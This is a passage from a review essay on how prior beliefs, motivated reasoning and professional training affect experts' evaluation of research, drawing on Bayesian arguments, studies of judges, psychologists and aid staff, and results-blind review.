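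The defence therefore predicts a larger agreement effect for firmer beliefs, as Koehler found among his graduate students. It may also explain a result in a conference poster by Doebel and Hassani (2023), *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*. Beliefs about the hypothesis influenced how both groups evaluated invented findings, but the effect was larger among the scientists. Scientists probably hold firmer views about psychology than students do, but they also have more at stake in it, so motivated reasoning predicts the same difference.

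This argument alone doesn't justify calling a surprising study worthless. On these numbers, even someone certain that telepathy doesn't exist should give a study that reports evidence for it a 0.32 probability of being sound, because sound studies sometimes get the wrong answer by chance.

A sceptic may have reason to doubt a successful telepathy study, because the flaws in Koehler's bad reports, such as poor separation of sender and receiver, would tend to make telepathy appear to work. Suppose that flawed telepathy studies succeed 90% of the time, not 50%. The sceptic's estimate that a successful study is sound then falls further, to 0.21. But a parapsychologist who puts the probability of telepathy at 0.9 should raise her estimate for a failed study from 0.7 to 0.81, because a flawed study would probably have succeeded. To justify marking the failed study down, she would need to suspect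 a different kind of flaw, such as conditions that prevent telepathy from working. The defence of doubting surprising results therefore depends on which mistakes are common in a field as well as on what the reader believes.

### Counting the prior belief twice

The expert should also become considerably less confident in the hypothesis, even though she thinks the study is more likely flawed than sound. The hypothesis is true in 198 of the 276 cases in which the study disagrees with her, so her belief in it should fall from 0.9 to 0.72.

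Suppose she instead marks the study down to 0.46 and then asks how much a study of that quality should change a belief of 0.9. She arrives at 0.81, so her belief falls only half as much as it should. She has used her prior belief twice, first to discredit the study and then as the starting point for updating on the discredited study. The correct figure of 0.72 already allowed for the possibility that the study was flawed.

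Her rating of 0.46 is correct as a judgement of the study. Treating it as independent of the hypothesis is a mistake, because among the contrary studies in the table, the hypothesis is true in half of the sound ones and nine tenths of the flawed ones.

Counting a prior belief twice makes people more confident on average, whatever the evidence. Before reading the study, a careful expert has a 72.4% chance of ending up at 0.97 and a 27.6% chance of ending up at 0.72, which averages to the 0.9 she started with. An expert who counts her belief twice will end up at 0.98 or 0.81, an average of 0.93, so she can expect a study to make her more convinced even before anyone has run it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) defines different kinds of bias by how they depart from the rule that the average should equal the starting belief. In "confirmatory updating", a person's belief in a claim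 rises on average whenever it was high enough at the start.

Two conflicting studies of equal quality should cancel out, so someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 should stay at 0.9. If she counts her belief twice, she ends up at about 0.95, while an opponent who began at 0.1 ends up at about 0.05. This movement further apart is called attitude polarization. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought that readers could reasonably trust a study less because its result was implausible, as with reports of herbal cures for cancer. They wrote that the "sin" of the students in their study was to use evidence already judged in this way to strengthen the belief behind the judgement.

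The economists Hsiaw and Cheng describe the same mistake in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement* and call it pre-screening. In pre-screening, people first use what an expert tells them to judge the expert's credibility, then decide how much weight to give it. Hsiaw and Cheng argue that this is why people who disagree about the climate or medicine also tend to disagree about which experts to trust.

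People can show confirmation bias without wanting a particular conclusion. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, attribute it to limited memory. In their example, a woman has no opinion about vaccines, but her neighbour keeps telling her they are dangerous. The first warning makes her slightly wary. The next fits what she now suspects, so she trusts him more and finds his later warnings more convincing. To reason correctly, she would have to remember that her trust in him and her fear of vaccines depend on each other. Pilgrim and colleagues argue that people can't keep track of many such connections, so they treat the two beliefs as independent.

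In peer review, a referee and an editor can together count the same doubt twice, even if each reasons well alone. The referee reports that the methods are weak, partly because the result surprised her. The editor, who shares her view of the hypothesis, treats her report as independent evidence about the methods and discounts the result. His confidence in their shared view ends up at 0.81 when it should be 0.72. A referee who finds a result implausible would do less harm by saying so and grading the methods as the paper describes them.

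### When rational people can move apart

In the example above, a contrary study lowers everyone's belief to some degree because everyone agrees on which answer it favours. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) ask in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* when the same evidence could properly move two people in opposite directions. They imagine two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so each becomes more confident that a different player will win, without either making an error of reasoning.

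They proved a more general result for two people who agree on how a hypothesis, the evidence and one background factor are related. Their beliefs can diverge only if what they think about the background factor affects how they interpret the evidence in some way other than through the hypothesis. In computer simulations that assigned random probabilities to relationships of this kind, beliefs diverged in about 5% to 12% of trials.

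One of their examples is the death penalty experiment. Suppose that a supporter of the death penalty believes with probability 0.8 that it deters crime. She also believes that most researchers disagree with her, and that researchers who are wrong tend to bias their studies towards their own opinion. She then reads one study on each side. Conflicting results are more likely if the experts are wrong, because their bias then pushes results away from the truth. She therefore takes the conflict as evidence that the experts are wrong and the death penalty deters crime. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, her belief rises to about 0.88, and that of an opponent with opposite assumptions falls from 0.2 to about 0.12.

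Jern and colleagues claim only that the original results can't rule out a rational explanation, not that the students of 1979 reasoned like this. Their model also gets one detail of the data wrong. It predicts that supporters who read the study against deterrence after the one in favour would become less confident on reading it, but they became slightly more confident. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) goes further and argues that the students' bias "cannot be viewed as irrational", because opposed views can drift apart for a while under Bayes' rule before repeated evidence brings them together. That conclusion doesn't follow, because poor reasoning may produce the same pattern. Guess and Coppock found that people generally moved towards the evidence, so there may have been little polarization to explain.

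To control what people assumed, Jern and colleagues ran an experiment on 417 lay people recruited online. Each participant saw a chart of how often patients with certain symptoms had each of four invented diseases, which were grouped into two classes, and judged which class a new patient's disease belonged to. Participants then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the result that supported the participant's first judgement indicated a common disease, and the other indicated a rare one. The rare-disease result was therefore probably false, and a rational participant should have become more certain of the first judgement. In a control condition, the results indicated only the classes, so participants had no reason to become more or less certain.

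When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in the control condition. In a third condition, where a rational participant should have become less certain, 63% did so, compared with 39%. The participants had no reason to care which disease the patient had, so wishful thinking can't explain the differences. But many participants did not respond as the theory recommends. Without the extra question, the most common response in the first condition was to become less certain.

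### What the defence does not cover

A referee needs to use a study's result only to judge what the paper leaves out. If the paper describes how the experimenters randomised, the sceptic and the parapsychologist can both read the description, and knowing whether the experiment found telepathy adds nothing to what they know about the procedure. In the formula, if a referee is certain that a study is sound, no result can change that. A surprising result can justify suspecting a coding mistake, a broken instrument or fraud, none of which a methods section would reveal, but it gives no reason to call a described procedure inadequate.

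The smaller agreement effect for randomisation in Koehler's studies is roughly what this distinction predicts. But it doesn't clear the scientists of bias, because biased referees who could find no specific fault would produce the same pattern. And to the extent that the result did affect how they graded a procedure they could read about, the defence doesn't justify those grades.

This view also explains missed errors poorly. Most of Mahoney's referees overlooked an impossible group size when they liked the result, but eight children cannot be divided into groups of three, whatever a referee believes about rewards. A partial defence is that checking takes time. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) presents a model in which a rational person looks harder at information that contradicts her beliefs, provided that processing it takes neither very little nor very much effort.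 In the worked example, the contrary study has a 0.54 probability of being flawed and the welcome one only 0.21, so a search for flaws is more than twice as likely to succeed in the contrary study.

A reader may be justified in checking a surprising paper more closely than an expected one for her own purposes. But a referee who does the same has no grounds for giving the unchecked paper a high grade for its methods, because finding no errors is evidence of quality only if she looked for them. Journals also ask referees to check every paper, and a referee who saves time on papers whose results she welcomes leaves readers to deal with any errors she missed.

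A more basic difficulty is that Bayes' rule can be applied to any prior belief. Under the rule, an astrologer who puts the probability that horoscopes work at 0.9 can discount a study in which horoscopes failed, just as a psychologist who doubts them can discount one in which they worked. Both camps in Koehler's second study could have followed the rule perfectly, and at least one would still have been wrong about telepathy. Following the rule makes a person's beliefs consistent, but their accuracy depends on how the person arrived at the prior.

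Good sources for that number are scarce. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* discusses the prior probabilities that Ioannidis, a critic of medical research, assigned to different kinds of study, from 1 in 1,001 for exploratory research that tests large numbers of possibilities to between 1 in 4 and 2 in 3 for meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies. These are reasoned estimates rather than measurements. *The Bayesian audit* recommends stating such numbers openly and checking how the conclusion changes across a plausible range. For example, if a referee lowered her 0.9 to 0.7, her rating of the contrary study would rise from 0.46 to 0.61.

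Doubting surprising results has both helped and misled physicists. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin describe the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. The statistics were strong, but many physicists suspected a mistake because the result contradicted relativity, and investigators eventually found a faulty fibre-optic connection. Trpin and Justin also discuss Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly off because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later physicists often got better figures but played them down because they differed from his, which delayed the correction for decades.

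Trpin and Justin then simulated researchers who estimate a set of probabilities from repeated observations. Some accepted all the evidence, while others rejected any that made their beliefs fit together less well. Rejecting evidence helped when much of it was random error. It led them away from the truth when there was little error or when the errors were all in the same direction.

Starting beliefs may matter less over many studies. In the mathematical model of *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, the chance of a false claim being accepted depends strongly on initial beliefs only when experiments are very error-prone and standards of evidence are weak. But this assumes that contrary results get published. If referees reject them as implausible, nobody sees the evidence that would have corrected a mistaken belief.

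### Results against the author's own theory

Authors have prior beliefs too. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, imagines two scientists, Alex and Bea, who have spent years publishing papers supporting rival theories. Each now completes an experiment that supports Alex's theory. Eidels asks whether Bea's result should count for more because it contradicts her past work. It seems unfair to give identical results different weight if the two studies were equally rigorous, but he finds something compelling in Bea's change of position and leaves the question open.

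The earlier arithmetic suggests that the answer depends on what flawed studies tend to find. If flaws push results in either direction equally often, Alex's and Bea's results are equally informative, and either one should raise a neutral reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.78. But if flawed studies support their author's theory 80% of the time, the probability should be 0.74 after Alex's study and 0.84 after Bea's. Bea's result is stronger evidence because flaws in her study would probably have produced the opposite result. If the reader knew that both studies were sound, the difference would disappear.

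Eidels also discusses Daryl Bem's 2011 paper on seeing into the future. In its first experiment, 100 people guessed which of two curtains on a screen would hide an erotic picture and were right 53.1% of the time. Kekecs and colleagues repeated the experiment at ten sites with 2,115 people and found a success rate of 49.89% over 37,836 trials. They also had the leading investigators complete a questionnaire about their belief in the paranormal, so readers can compare the researchers' beliefs with their results. Eidels also leaves open whether and how readers should use that information.

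### Telling sound doubt from motivated reasoning

People usually expect what they hope for. A sceptic who has spent a career criticising parapsychology, for example, doubts telepathy and would also be embarrassed if it turned out to be real. A larger agreement effect among people with firm beliefs therefore cannot distinguish careful use of prior beliefs from motivated reasoning, and neither can a difference between two camps.

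Researchers can learn more by measuring people's preferences separately from their prior beliefs. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies with 4,010 participants, all lay partisans judging politically relevant science. Some rated a study's quality before knowing whether its result suited their side, and their ratings served as an impartial benchmark for people who rated the same study knowing the result. Participants' preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased their ratings, so prior beliefs don't explain the whole effect.

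This is the best evidence here that people's wishes affect how they rate research, but it comes from lay people and concerns politics. It also depends on how well the researchers measured beliefs. If a participant's stated belief captured only part of what she expected, her preference might appear to affect her ratings only because it reflected the rest of her expectations. If Koehler is right, some of what the studies count as bias from prior beliefs may be justified.

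Measuring what referees believe after reading a study can reveal errors that their quality ratings miss. If two referees both rate the contrary study at 0.46, the one whose belief ends up at 0.72 has reasoned correctly, but the one whose belief ends up at 0.81 has not. Studies of how psychologists revise their beliefs after a replication can look for this difference, though too small a revision could come from forgetting as easily as from wishful thinking.

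A clearer test would use experts whose hopes and expectations conflict, such as an oncologist who has spent ten years developing a drug and now doubts that it works. If she rates the same trial methods higher when the drug succeeds than when it fails, her hopes have influenced her more than her expectations. The opposite pattern would mean that her expectations had more influence.

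## The view that professional training protects expert judgement

Defenders of expert judgement claim that training gives professionals habits of attention that protect their judgement within their own field, even if they are as partisan as other people about everything else. The best evidence for this comes from the law rather than from science.

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to rule on the same two invented court cases as if they were the judge. About half the judges sat in trial courts and half in appeal courts, and most had responded to an invitation at a judicial conference. The students came from four law schools and had completed at least one semester. Participants knew the study was about legal reasoning, but not what it was testing.

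### Two cases with irrelevant politics

In the water case, a law forbids leaving junk or debris in a national wildlife preserve. The defendants have left 400 refillable water containers in protected desert on the Mexican border, and the court must decide whether the containers count as junk or debris. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had put the water there for people entering the United States illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who meant to drink it while building a fence to keep such people out.

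Who left the containers has no bearing on whether they are debris, but it affects which side a reader wants to win. Kahan and colleagues measured participants' outlooks with four questions, on matters such as equal rights and the distribution of wealth. They asked these after the cases, to avoid prompting participants to think about politics while ruling. They expected people who favour social hierarchy and self-reliance to be harder on the aid workers, and people who favour equality and shared responsibility to be harder on the fence builders. The table gives the percentage in each group who ruled that the defendants had broken the law.

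| Who decided | What they favour | Aid workers left the water | Fence builders left the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Hierarchy and self-reliance | 77% | 41% |
| Public | Equality and shared responsibility | 52% | 74% |
| Law students | Hierarchy and self-reliance | 63% | 36% |
| Law students | Equality and shared responsibility | 43% | 32% |
| Lawyers | Hierarchy and self-reliance | 40% | 33% |
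| Lawyers | Equality and shared responsibility | 33% | 25% |

Among the public, one camp was 36 points harsher on the aid workers and the other 22 points harsher on the fence builders. On average, people were 29 points more likely to find a violation when that verdict suited their outlook. Lawyers of both outlooks were 7 or 8 points harsher on the aid workers, so their politics made no difference. The judges' rulings also varied little between versions, and not in the pattern political bias would produce.

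The police case concerned an officer who leaked confidential information about a citizen and said he did not know this was illegal. The offence required him to have acted "knowingly", and the court had to decide whether that meant knowing he was breaking the law. In one version, he warned a family planning centre offering information about abortion that a job applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, he warned a religious centre that counselled women against abortion about a pro-choice applicant. Members of the public again tended to favour the verdict that suited their outlook, though less strongly, while between 82% and 95% of lawyers found a violation whatever their outlook and whichever centre he had helped.

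Across both cases, Kahan and colleagues estimate that members of the public were 22 percentage points (± 6) more likely to reach a verdict that suited their politics. For judges, the estimate was −5 points (± 12), even though their political differences showed elsewhere. They disagreed about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana along the same lines as everyone else.

In the water case, the law students' average swing was 8 points, which fits the usual description of them as falling between the public and the lawyers. In the police case, their average swing was 18 points, compared with 11 for the public. These figures are rough because each student percentage comes from a few dozen people. But the group included second- and third-year students as well as first-years, and law school had evidently given them little protection.

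### Why training might work

Kahan and colleagues explain the result with an idea from Karl Llewellyn, a twentieth-century legal scholar. Llewellyn attributed lawyers' frequent agreement about how a case will end, even when the formal rules allow more than one outcome, to "situation sense". This is an ability to recognise what type of dispute a case is, and so which of its facts matter. Lawyers acquire it by handling many cases.

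Howard Margolis, who studied how experts judge risk, gave a similar account of professional skill in general. Strong chess players have seen thousands of positions and win mainly by recognising which ones are promising, not by calculating further ahead. A good doctor likewise needs to recognise a few plausible diseases from the first symptoms to know which tests to order. Experts use slow, conscious reasoning to review their successes and failures, which gradually makes their first impressions more reliable.

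On this account, a lawyer who reads the water case soon sees that it raises the question of whether a useful object left for later use can be rubbish, and treats the border fence as background. A reader without legal training doesn't have that question in mind, and so finds the fence the most interesting detail.

The view that professional training protects judgement is more specific than the view that experts are clever or careful. Cleverness may even make bias worse. In several studies that Kahan and colleagues cite, the people who were best at deliberate reasoning were the most politically divided over climate change and guns. Judges average 1.23 correct answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, compared with about 0.65 in the general population. If judges brought only reasoning ability to a case, they should have been at least as divided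 as the public.

Practising lawyers, who are paid to take sides, showed the same protection as judges, so it does not seem to come from a judge's duty to be neutral. The protection did not extend to questions about climate or drugs. Kahan and colleagues therefore conclude that it is specific to legal reasoning.

An earlier experiment used a task closer to judging research. As Kahan and colleagues describe it, Redding and Reppucci (1999) gave judges and law students social-science studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. In both groups, people's opinions were related to whether they would let the studies decide if the penalty was constitutional. But opinions influenced only the students' answers about whether a court should admit the studies as evidence. Admitting evidence is a routine task with established criteria, and it resembles grading a study's methods. Kahan and colleagues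 point out that the constitutional question also involves moral values that a judge may legitimately consult, so the judges' answers need not have been biased.

### How far the legal evidence reaches

The interval around the judges' estimate, −17 to 7 points, rules out a bias as large as the public's but not one about a third as large. The judges were also volunteers who knew that researchers were comparing their legal reasoning with that of other groups. Any who suspected that the comparison was about fairness had good reason to answer carefully.

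The study compared different people at each career stage and did not follow anyone through training. People who reason less politically about law may be more likely to stay in the profession or become judges. That would matter little to someone who only needs an impartial judge, but it would mean that training more people would not produce more impartial judges.

The cases may also have been easier for lawyers than for other people. Kahan and colleagues chose wording whose meaning dictionaries and grammar could not settle, and the public split roughly evenly on most versions. Yet large majorities of lawyers and judges agreed on each answer. When nine in ten lawyers agree, political views can do little to change the result. A question that divides the profession would be a harder and more relevant test, because editors most need impartial referees for studies on questions that divide a field.

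Most importantly, the experiment tested the effect of people's wishes rather than their expectations, since nobody had a prior belief about whether these containers were debris. It is therefore evidence that lawyers can resist motivated reasoning, but it is weak evidence about a referee who doubts a result because earlier studies found the opposite. Kahan and colleagues do address such doubt, arguing that the weight given to new evidence should depend on the methods that produced it, and that basing it on existing beliefs is confirmation bias. Koehler defends the scientists he studied by arguing the opposite, that prior beliefs can properly affect this weight.

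Studies of real courts are less reassuring. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) report in *Biased Policy Professionals* that Sunstein (2006) found that the same judge votes more ideologically on a panel of politically like-minded colleagues than on a mixed one. Kahan and colleagues object to such studies in general because only some disputes reach court, and because moral values are sometimes a proper part of the law. But a judge's values presumably stay the same when the colleagues change, so the second objection does not easily explain Sunstein's result.

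In another set of experiments that Kahan and colleagues discuss, bankruptcy judges were less willing to cancel a student's debts if she had spent the money on a spring-break holiday than if she had spent it on visiting and caring for her mother, who had cancer. The judges' politics made no difference in these experiments either. Kahan and colleagues argue that the reason for the spending was relevant because the judges had to decide whether the student had borrowed honestly. If they are wrong, legal training protects judges better against party loyalty than against sympathy.

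### Whether psychologists change their minds

Nobody has repeated the courtroom experiment with scientists, but researchers have examined whether scientists change their beliefs when somebody repeats a well-known study. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) followed 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards. Each read summaries of up to three published findings that many laboratories were about to test again with large samples, and stated their beliefs about them. One finding was that Americans expect a rich person to live further north in a city than a poor person, while people in Hong Kong expect the reverse. Twelve to 18 months later, when the new results were public, the psychologists read a summary of them and stated their beliefs again.

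To judge whether someone has changed her mind enough, a researcher needs to know how firmly she first believed the finding. McDiarmid calculated a separate target for each psychologist and finding, using Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. He treated any effect below 0.1 as trivial.

1. The psychologist gives her best estimate of the true effect and the probability that it is more than trivial.
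2. McDiarmid fits a bell curve to those two answers. The surer she is, the narrower the curve.
3. He draws another bell curve around the effect that the replication found, and makes it narrower the more precise the replication was.
4. He combines the curves, giving the narrower one more weight. The share of the combined curve above 0.1 is the probability she should now give.

Suppose an expert estimates an effect at 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Her estimate is almost three times as uncertain as the replication's, so she should give the replication most of the weight. Her confidence that the effect exceeds 0.1 should fall from 85% to 27%.

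| Average probability that the effect is more than trivial | Before the replication | After it | What the calculation recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief should fall | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Belief should rise | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists revised their beliefs in the right direction, and by a large amount when a replication failed. They made about 60% of the recommended downward revision and 40% of the recommended upward revision. Confirmation bias would make people slow to accept results that contradict their beliefs and quick to accept results that support them. These psychologists revised too little in both cases, so a general reluctance to change their beliefs, or a general distrust of replications, fits the figures better.

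McDiarmid also tested whether psychologists defended findings they liked. He asked some of them to grade the replication's methods before and after learning the result. If results affect grades for methods, people who had believed in an effect should have lowered their grades when the replication failed to find it. One analysis showed a slight tendency to do this, but it was no longer significant in two others. This test is more direct than Mahoney's because the same person graded the same methods twice. But the grades had only three levels, which could have hidden small changes. Multi-laboratory replications are also hard to fault, since the teams publish their plans in advance and consult the original researchers.

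The psychologists had also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they wanted each finding to survive. When a replication went badly, those who wanted the finding to survive reduced their belief more than others did, because their initial belief was stronger. Among psychologists with the same initial belief, each extra point on the scale left the final probability about 2 points higher, a small effect compared with the average shortfall of more than 20 points. Psychologists who claimed special knowledge of confirmation bias did no better than the rest. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one may be wrong, came slightly closer to the target.

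The psychologists may have had good reasons to discount the replications, such as differences from the original studies, so McDiarmid looked at only the cases in which the psychologist had called the replication high in quality and its differences from the original minor. Belief in these cases should have fallen to 4% or risen to 98%, but it fell only to 17% and rose only to 83%. The calculation assumes that beliefs follow a bell curve, but people's real curves would have to be nearly three times narrower than the ones he drew to remove the shortfall. A bigger worry is that many participants probably guessed the purpose of the study and tried to look open-minded. His results show that psychologists are fairly willing to change their minds, but because he did not test lay people, they don't show that this willingness comes from training.

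Protzko and Simons (2019), in *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, studied scientists who were running replications themselves. They asked contributors to six multi-laboratory projects how strongly they believed in the original effect and how large they thought it was. They asked before the scientists collected data, after each had seen the results from their own laboratory, and after the results from all the laboratories were in. The 214 scientists who took part changed their beliefs more than an ideal reasoner, again the standard of comparison, would have on the same evidence. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the hypothesis collapsed, almost regardless of the size of the effect they had found.

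Suppose one laboratory finds an effect of 0.2 and another finds none, each with a standard error of 0.12. Neither result is statistically significant, but taken alone, the first implies roughly an 80% chance that the true effect is above 0.1, and the second only a 20% chance. Treating both simply as failures discards most of what the experiments measured.

So one group of scientists changed their minds too little and another too much. McDiarmid's participants read short summaries, while the others had done the work themselves, and people who volunteer to replicate a study may already suspect that it will fail. But both groups had difficulty turning data into a degree of belief. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023) suggests the same difficulty. Only about 2% of the researchers in its two studies weighed a set of replications by Bayes'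 rule. Many counted how many replications were significant, and many overestimated the support for a theory even when only one or two were.

The replication studies are reassuring about scientists' motives, since neither shows researchers clinging to their beliefs as Mahoney's referees seemed to. But the researchers made large errors on this task, even though their training is supposed to give them a better grasp of statistics than lay people have.

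### Professionals who read evidence through their beliefs

In their conference poster, Doebel and Hassani reported that prior beliefs influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates. Everyone in the study could recognise a weak correlation, but only the graduate students and faculty recognised weak experimental results. This suggests that professional skill and partiality can increase together.

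Banuri and colleagues surveyed 2,878 people whose job is to turn research into advice. They were professional staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development, the ministry that then ran the country's foreign aid. Some saw a small table of results from a skin cream trial, which gave the number of patients whose rash had got better or worse with and without the cream. Others saw the same numbers presented as the number of districts where the incomes of the poorest 40% had risen or fallen, with and without an increase in the minimum wage. Participants then said which of two opposite conclusions the data supported.

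Suppose that 200 patients who used a cream improved and 100 got worse, while 100 patients who didn't use it improved and 30 got worse. Only 67% of users improved, compared with 77% of non-users. Yet the cream seems to help, because twice as many users improved as got worse, and twice as many users as non-users improved. These numbers are invented, but the ones in Banuri and colleagues' task mislead in the same way, so a person who trusts a first impression will usually be wrong.

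With the skin-cream labels, 65% of staff chose the right conclusion. With the minimum-wage labels, 45% did, which is worse than tossing a coin.

That 20-point drop is not a measure of political bias, because the minimum-wage story may have been harder for everyone. It described an observational study instead of an experiment, and included details such as the movement of people and capital between districts. Better evidence comes from another question, which asked staff to place themselves on a ten-point scale between wanting more equal incomes and wanting larger differences as an incentive. When the data showed that minimum wages had lowered the incomes of the poor, the strongest egalitarians were 6.3 points less likely than people in the middle to read the table correctly. When the data showed the opposite, the people most in favour of inequality were 7.2 points less likely to do so. These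 views made no difference to how staff read the skin-cream table.

Staff had only to identify which conclusion the numbers supported, which they could do even if they thought the study worthless. The argument that a surprising study is probably flawed therefore does not justify their mistakes. Staff also rated the study's quality separately, and the link between their views on inequality and their mistakes remained when Banuri and colleagues adjusted for those ratings.

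Economists did better than their colleagues on both tables, as did people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. But the gap in accuracy between the two labels was no smaller for economists, and specialists in poverty did not differ significantly from other staff. Training had improved the economists' accuracy in general but had not made them more resistant to a politically charged label.

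Banuri and colleagues included no lay group, so they cannot say whether aid staff are more or less biased than the public on this task. They also tested staff for a different error, one that does not involve prior beliefs. Staff chose between two treatments for an epidemic, one with a certain outcome and one with a risky outcome. Only 22% chose the risky treatment when the consequences were described as lives saved, but 65% chose it when they were described as deaths. The figures for university students in a famous earlier experiment were 28% and 78%, so this is another case in which professionals did little better than students.

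Dercon (2016), in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, cautions that these results do not mean the organisations themselves are biased, because each person answered an online survey alone, whereas real advice passes through colleagues. In a small follow-up, 81 of the ministry's economists answered the questions alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. The pairs read the minimum-wage table about 12% more accurately, although seeing it twice may explain some of the improvement. Discussion did not reduce the effect of describing the epidemic differently. Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion helps when one person can show another the right answer.

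Foreign-policy experts responded more like Mahoney's referees. Tetlock (1999), in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, asked them to judge new archival evidence about past events, and found them readier to criticise the research when it contradicted their own view of history. Political beliefs may also affect what experts produce. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2015), whom Banuri and colleagues cite, used software to estimate economists' politics from their earlier papers, and found that these estimates predicted the size of the effects the economists later published on subjects such as taxes and labour supply. Having a doctorate clearly does not remove the link between politics and findings, though some of that link could run the other way, if economists took up their politics because of what they had learned.

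### What the protected experts had in common

Familiarity with the task cannot be the whole explanation. Judges interpret statutes for a living, but aid economists also read evidence for a living, and the referees in Mahoney's experiment were doing what journals normally asked of them. Familiarity may still be necessary, since judges lost their advantage when the subject was climate or drugs. The task matters as well as the topic. A biologist who judges an AI debate about biology knows the subject, but she was not trained to choose between two systems that argue for opposite answers.

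Whether the experts had shared standards distinguishes the cases better. Lawyers of every outlook agreed on how to read the word "knowingly", whereas Mahoney's referees often differed by a full category when grading the same methods. Koehler's scientists fit this pattern too, since a study's results affected their specific ratings less than their general ones. A biased judgement looks like any other difference of opinion unless the profession has a common answer, in which case a member who departs from it for political reasons has to notice that she is doing so.

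The minimum-wage table seems to be an exception, since arithmetic is as firm a standard as any. But about a third of the staff could not apply it correctly even when the data were about a skin cream. A standard only protects people's judgement if they use it out of habit, which may be why economists were more accurate overall and why working in pairs seemed to help.

Feedback might explain how such habits form. Margolis's account depends on experts learning which of their judgements were wrong. Higher courts overturn a judge's mistakes and explain why, but a referee seldom finds out whether a paper she rejected was correct, and a historian cannot rerun the Cold War to test an explanation of it. None of these studies measured feedback, so this explanation is a guess. Feedback from a higher court also teaches a judge only to agree with other judges. Kahan and colleagues measured whether judges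 split along political lines, not whether their judgements were correct, and a whole profession can agree on a mistake. Referees in a field that shares a false belief may learn to find fault with any study that contradicts it.

The evidence on personal stake is limited. The judges had nothing to gain from either verdict. McDiarmid's psychologists cared about some of the findings, but their reputations or funding did not necessarily depend on them. Abramowitz and colleagues attributed their referees' verdicts to ego involvement, but inferred that involvement from the referees' general political views.

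In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied reviewers with a more obvious interest in the outcome, who judged grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Such a reviewer may understand the proposal better than anyone else on the committee, but may also want more money for that line of research. To separate expertise from bias, Li compared the committees' decisions with the publications and citations the research later produced. Closeness indicates bias if it raises the scores of weak and strong proposals alike, and expertise if it makes scores follow later success more closely.

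Li found that reviewers were more favourable to work close to their own, but also better at judging its quality. She concluded that expertise improved the quality of the funded research slightly more than bias reduced it. Replacing these reviewers with impartial ones who knew the area less well could therefore have made funding decisions worse.

Li's balance does not carry over directly to confirmation bias, because favouring one's own area is different from favouring results one agrees with. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, particularly if the people who cite a paper share the reviewer's tastes. But unlike Li's study, the matched-manuscript experiments did not measure how well reviewers judged quality. Mahoney could show that referees graded the same methods differently, but not whether their reports still separated good studies from bad ones better than a neutral outsider's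 would have.

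## The view that procedures protect better than expertise does

Reformers of peer review think individual scientists don't have to be impartial, as long as procedures keep their preferences from deciding what journals publish and what readers believe.

Research on lawyers gives this view some support. The lawyers whom Kahan and colleagues tested ignored their politics when they ruled on a case, but lawyers who represent a client are less impartial. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) discusses a study of settlement decisions in some 2,000 California civil trials. In 61% of cases, plaintiffs turned down an offer better than what they went on to win, and in 24%, defendants made the equivalent mistake. The lawyers' years of experience and the ranking of their law schools made no difference. In a related experiment,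 students who played prosecutor or defence counsel leaned towards their own side when predicting the court's ruling, even with €100 on offer for a correct prediction.

### Reviewing a study before it has a result

The strictest form of the results-blind review that Mahoney suggested is the Registered Report, which the journal *Cortex* launched in 2013 and which over 300 journals have since adopted, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. It works in five steps:

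1. The authors submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting any data.
2. Referees judge whether the question is interesting enough and whether the plan can answer it.
3. If both answers are yes, the editor grants "in principle acceptance", a promise to publish the paper whatever the study finds.
4. The authors run the study. They may add exploratory analyses, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and only if the editor approves.
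5. The journal publishes the full paper, provided the authors kept to the plan and discuss the results appropriately.

In *Registered Reports*, Nosek and Lakens (2014) argue that once referees know the results, their existing beliefs are likely to influence how they rate a study's quality, and that motivated reasoning makes it easy to invent explanations for an unexpected finding. A referee who reads only the study's plan has no result to agree or disagree with, so the agreement effect measured in matched-manuscript experiments cannot affect the decision, however biased the referee is.

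The format also prevents people from counting a prior belief twice. The expert who marked a contrary study down from 0.7 to 0.46 would have graded its plan at 0.7, whatever the study later found. Readers can then apply their own doubts to the result once, because the grade doesn't already include hers. The drawback is that her grade can't reflect hidden faults that the result might reveal, such as a coding mistake, so somebody has to look for those at the second stage.

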